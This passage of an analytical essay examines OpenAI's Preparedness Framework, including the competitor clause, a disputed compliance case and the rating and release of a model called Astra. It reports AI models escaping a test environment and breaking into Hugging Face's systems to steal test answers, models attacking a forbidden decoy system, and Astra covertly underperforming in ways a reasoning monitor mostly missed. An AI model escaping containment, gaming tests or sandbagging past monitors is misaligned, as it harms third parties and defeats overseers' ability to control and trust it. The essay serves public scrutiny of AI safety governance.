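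A more basic problem with their test is that no voluntary policy could pass it, however well written. They point out that the framework is physically just a PDF, and the same is true of any such policy. A company's promise constrains it mainly because breaking it would be visible and embarrassing. That works for a promise to hold a yearly drill, because staff and outsiders can tell whether the drill happened. It works badly for a promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk, because a breach is harder to identify. By this measure, version 2 binds OpenAI less than the beta did, even where the new procedure is better.

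Stein-Perlman also expects OpenAI to do whatever its leadership wants. But he found version 2 more sensibly structured and clearer about how tests and safeguards relate. He liked its wide scope, which includes powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use.

### The competitor clause

Section 4.3 of version 2 deals with a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, on three conditions:

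- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the rival, and shares information to support that claim.

Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does extend to Critical systems, but it also requires that the rival lack comparable safeguards and that OpenAI meet the three conditions. It is unclear whether the clause could lift the halt on developing Critical models, since OpenAI refers only to adjusting "the level of safeguards". OpenAI's own summary was also inexact, because it mentioned only a rival that "releases" a dangerous system, while the clause also covers a rival that has only developed one. Including development is odd, since people who want to misuse a model can't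 switch to one that nobody has released.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on what people who want to misuse a model would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's poorly protected model creates a 2% yearly chance of severe harm, and that OpenAI's model would create a 0.1% chance with strict safeguards or 1% with looser ones.

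| Invented yearly chance of severe harm from both models | Strict safeguards at OpenAI | Looser safeguards at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Every misuser would use the rival's model anyway | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| The two risks add up | 2.1% | 3.0% |

If everyone who wanted to misuse a model would use the rival's anyway, OpenAI adds no risk by loosening its safeguards. The two models' risks could add up if OpenAI's model reached different people or was better at some step of an attack. Loosening would then raise the total risk by almost half, even though OpenAI's model would still be only half as risky as the rival's. The third condition permits the change in both cases. Only the first condition could rule it out, and OpenAI itself judges what counts as a meaningful increase. Mowshowitz warned that the clause would be an easy excuse when the rival's model was well behind OpenAI's, which is one of the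 situations where the risks are likely to add up.

Staying safer than the worst company also doesn't prevent a general decline. Imagine three companies that score 90 out of 100 for protection, and a fourth that scores 40 and releases a dangerous model. Each of the three could drop to 45 and truthfully claim to be safer than the fourth. The average would fall from 77.5 to about 44. Each might also conclude that its own change made no meaningful difference, because the others were cutting back anyway.

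A decline could start even without a reckless company. Suppose two companies' protections both score 90, but each company overrates its own by ten points. The first believes it is at 100, so it cuts back to 81, which it rates as 91, still above its rival's 90. The second sees a competitor at 81 and cuts back to 72, which it rates as 82. To prevent this, Mowshowitz proposed that a company invoking the clause should need a model no more capable than the rival's and safeguards that include all of the rival's and more, with a trusted outsider to confirm both.

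Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also thought the clause pointed to such a race. Mowshowitz and Stein-Perlman were more favourable. Mowshowitz thought that a reckless company would gain less if its competitors could follow, and he liked that OpenAI would have to admit the change publicly. Stein-Perlman didn't trust OpenAI to stay safer than its rivals, but he thought a promise to publish evidence was better than no promise, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

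This public admission is the best part of the clause, but OpenAI may not need the clause to take rivals into account. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply there. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker protection because a rival's model was already available, without ever announcing it. This means the number of times it formally invokes the clause would be a poor guide to how much competition affects its decisions.

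### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different answer to competition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

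OpenAI argues that without common rules, a cautious company falls behind. It cited its pause that September in training and testing its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". The competitor clause lets a careful company respond to a careless one by lowering its safeguards, whereas shared limits would require the careless company to raise its safeguards.

According to Constantin, OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts text, and regards it as the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models. This is surprising because OpenAI had rejected a single overall score in the Preparedness Framework. Companies may find perplexity easier to compare than a long set of hacking and biology tests. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they help an attacker, so it could at most supplement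 the framework's tests.

As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Unless someone can detect and penalise cheating, a company that kept to the limit could still lose ground to one that ignored it, and would again be tempted to lower its standards.

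## Has OpenAI kept to the framework?

Early complaints about OpenAI's conduct concerned hurried testing and a missing report. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date that May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The beta version of the framework set no minimum time for testing, so the rush did not violate its text, though it was hard to reconcile with the framework's purpose.

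In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, telling TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model. The beta version of the framework, which was still in force, contained no promise of a system card for every model. In version 2, dated a day later, OpenAI promised to publish results for "major deployments" but did not define the term.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's models then improved quickly at hacking. GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. OpenAI said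 it had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability but could not rule it out.

Under version 2, that rating meant OpenAI needed "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" (harm that a model causes on its own initiative) before using the model widely inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

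OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the group had misread it. The company said the protections apply only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

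In version 2, the words "in conjunction with" appear in a table column that describes the risk, which is that a model working alone could get around OpenAI's monitoring. The next column lists the required protections without that condition. OpenAI can argue that a protection is only necessary when the matching risk is present, and its separate entry on long-range autonomy partly supports that reading. But one of the listed ways to meet the requirement is to show that the model can't work autonomously, which would be pointless if the requirement applied only to autonomous models.

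OpenAI could therefore have complied by writing up the case it later made to reporters. That case was weakened by the company's admission that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI assumed the lower level for autonomy despite its uncertainty, though it assumed the higher level for hacking ability, which it was also unsure about. OpenAI's reading of the framework is strained, and under the more natural reading, the company violated it.

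### Which promises the law covers

The legal basis for the complaint was SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and bans misleading statements about compliance. Penalties can reach millions of dollars. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no outcome appears to have become public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write and change its own plan, and only forbids violating the plan or lying about it.

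In May 2026 OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework as the framework SB 53 requires. The same document is the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to comply with the EU AI Act, which the European Commission enforces. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach, with some practices that go beyond the law.

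The top tier for hacking in the newer Frontier Governance Framework has nearly the same definition as Critical in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, but only version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development at that level. The newer framework also mainly covers models released to the public, and covers internal use only "in some cases".

The promise to halt and the conditions in the competitor clause therefore appear to be voluntary, with only OpenAI's leadership and board to enforce them. OpenAI must also publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, but it has set no such deadline for the Preparedness Framework.

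### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. It later said those safeguards would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

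Several specialists thought the models had already reached the Critical threshold, which would have required OpenAI to stop work on them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. When Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, asked OpenAI about this, the company said only that it was conducting a thorough review.

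Johnston believed that, on a plain reading, the models met the definition of Critical. But he noted that one way to meet it requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the incident may not have been severe enough. The other way is a new kind of attack on a hardened target by a model given only a general goal. This seems to match the incident more closely, but it is still unclear whether the targets count as hardened.

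On 7 August OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Later tests support that rating. On 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Sol succeeded once and Astra, the company's next major model, succeeded ten times. These results don't settle how the unreleased model should be rated. OpenAI usually assumes the higher level when it can't rule it out, so it owed the public an explanation of why that model was not Critical.

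The incident also revived the February complaint. The models had reportedly worked alone for days, so OpenAI could no longer say that they lacked long-range autonomy. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated its monitoring on models used inside the company and on its frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

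Whether this broke version 2 depends on what counts as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI could say that a test is not a deployment, in which case the rule did not cover the test where the danger arose. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to isolate High models' workloads from other systems. OpenAI did have isolation in place, though the escape proved it inadequate. For any model at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools.

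### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the incident. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

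OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that research leaders for each of the three Tracked Categories report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its account. Both sides describe much the same arrangement but disagree about whether it is still a team.

Disbanding the Preparedness team would have violated the beta version of the framework, but version 2 doesn't require such a team and assigns duties to the Safety Advisory Group and to leadership. Moving specialists closer to the engineers may help the specialists act on what they find. But they may also depend more on people who want to ship the product, and fewer staff may see all the risks together.

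### Did OpenAI halt work on Astra?

Astra gave the framework its hardest test, because OpenAI had never before rated a model Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and promised to change the framework |
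| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Press accounts tended to treat the pauses as one, and OpenAI encouraged this by presenting the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities together on 18 August. It told reporters that the new controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI distinguished the pauses more clearly in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September.

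| Paused work | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet | Hugging Face incident | Case by case |
| Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including Astra | Hugging Face incident | After two weeks |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Higher safety and security standards, after both developments | 28 August |
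| Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | Possible Critical rating | As each piece of work met the requirements |

Only the last pause clearly followed from the rating, and it was partial. On 18 August, some Astra training and tests were continuing under the new controls, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

OpenAI could defend this by saying that version 2 requires a halt only at Critical, and that it did not rate Astra Critical until 1 September. That defence conflicts with how OpenAI applies the High rating. It rated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex High because it could not rule that level out, and its Frontier Governance Framework cites this practice as an example of the company's caution. By the same rule, Astra would have counted as Critical on 7 August.

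A better defence is that the halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate protections. On 7 August OpenAI listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI could say that these were its Critical standard and that it had stopped all work that didn't meet them. But outsiders have no standard against which to check the work that continued. The examples of safeguards in version 2 are for High models. The chapters on internal deployment and preparedness in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe many protections for Astra but set no general standard for how good a Critical model's protections must be.

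OpenAI set a stricter standard in the beta framework's hypothetical case, where a forecast of Critical capability was enough to stop training. Outside auditors, if qualified ones were available, would then confirm the protections before the model reached that level. With Astra, the warning came from a few days of tests on a model that probably already had the capability. In its August announcements, OpenAI mentioned plans for outside testing but no audit before training resumed.

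OpenAI made real sacrifices to slow down, and monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. This served the rule's purpose. But OpenAI stretched the rule's wording by interpreting "halt further development" to require less than most readers would have expected.

### The rating and the release

OpenAI was more cautious about the rating itself. Its experts gave Astra a goal and some standard tools, but no guidance on how to proceed. The model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and built working attacks on both. The attack on the browser's official version took 41 hours in all. Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's results to avoid the rating, or argued that two systems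 are not "many".

OpenAI also followed the framework's procedure for release. Staff wrote a Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and leadership decided the protections were sufficient. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. Four outside companies looked for ways around the full set of safeguards and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

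There is less evidence on whether Astra might cause harm on its own initiative. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks alongside a decoy system they were not supposed to attack. Sol targeted the decoy in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But on 9 September OpenAI added a caution that a model that doesn't fail in its tests may not be reliable elsewhere.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI conceded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The UK AI Security Institute also found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, though it did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent.

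Under version 2, OpenAI therefore had to show that its safeguards would hold up anyway. Its *Safety overview* (2026) stressed that the worrying results came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade monitors. Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning also caught every attack on the decoy. This is a reasonable answer for conspicuous attacks but weaker for underperformance, which leaves less evidence in a model's actions. OpenAI has not published a pass mark here, so nobody can show that it broke the rule, but this is the weakest part of its case for release.

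Press reaction to the slowdown was mixed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said it was possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risk. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* treated the slowdown as evidence that the framework was working, but said the real test was whether it would hold under commercial pressure. After the training pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning.

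### The update that came too late

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It did not promise changes until 18 August, when it already suspected Astra had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way, and OpenAI said the new text would bring together its safeguards for training and release. But two weeks later it rated Astra using the Critical definition from version 2, and on 22 September it was still applying the existing categories and levels to new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

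This was a failed forecast rather than strictly a broken promise, because OpenAI had stated an expectation. It still mattered in practice, because an update before Astra could have shown outsiders which protections a Critical model needed and when OpenAI could resume work on it.
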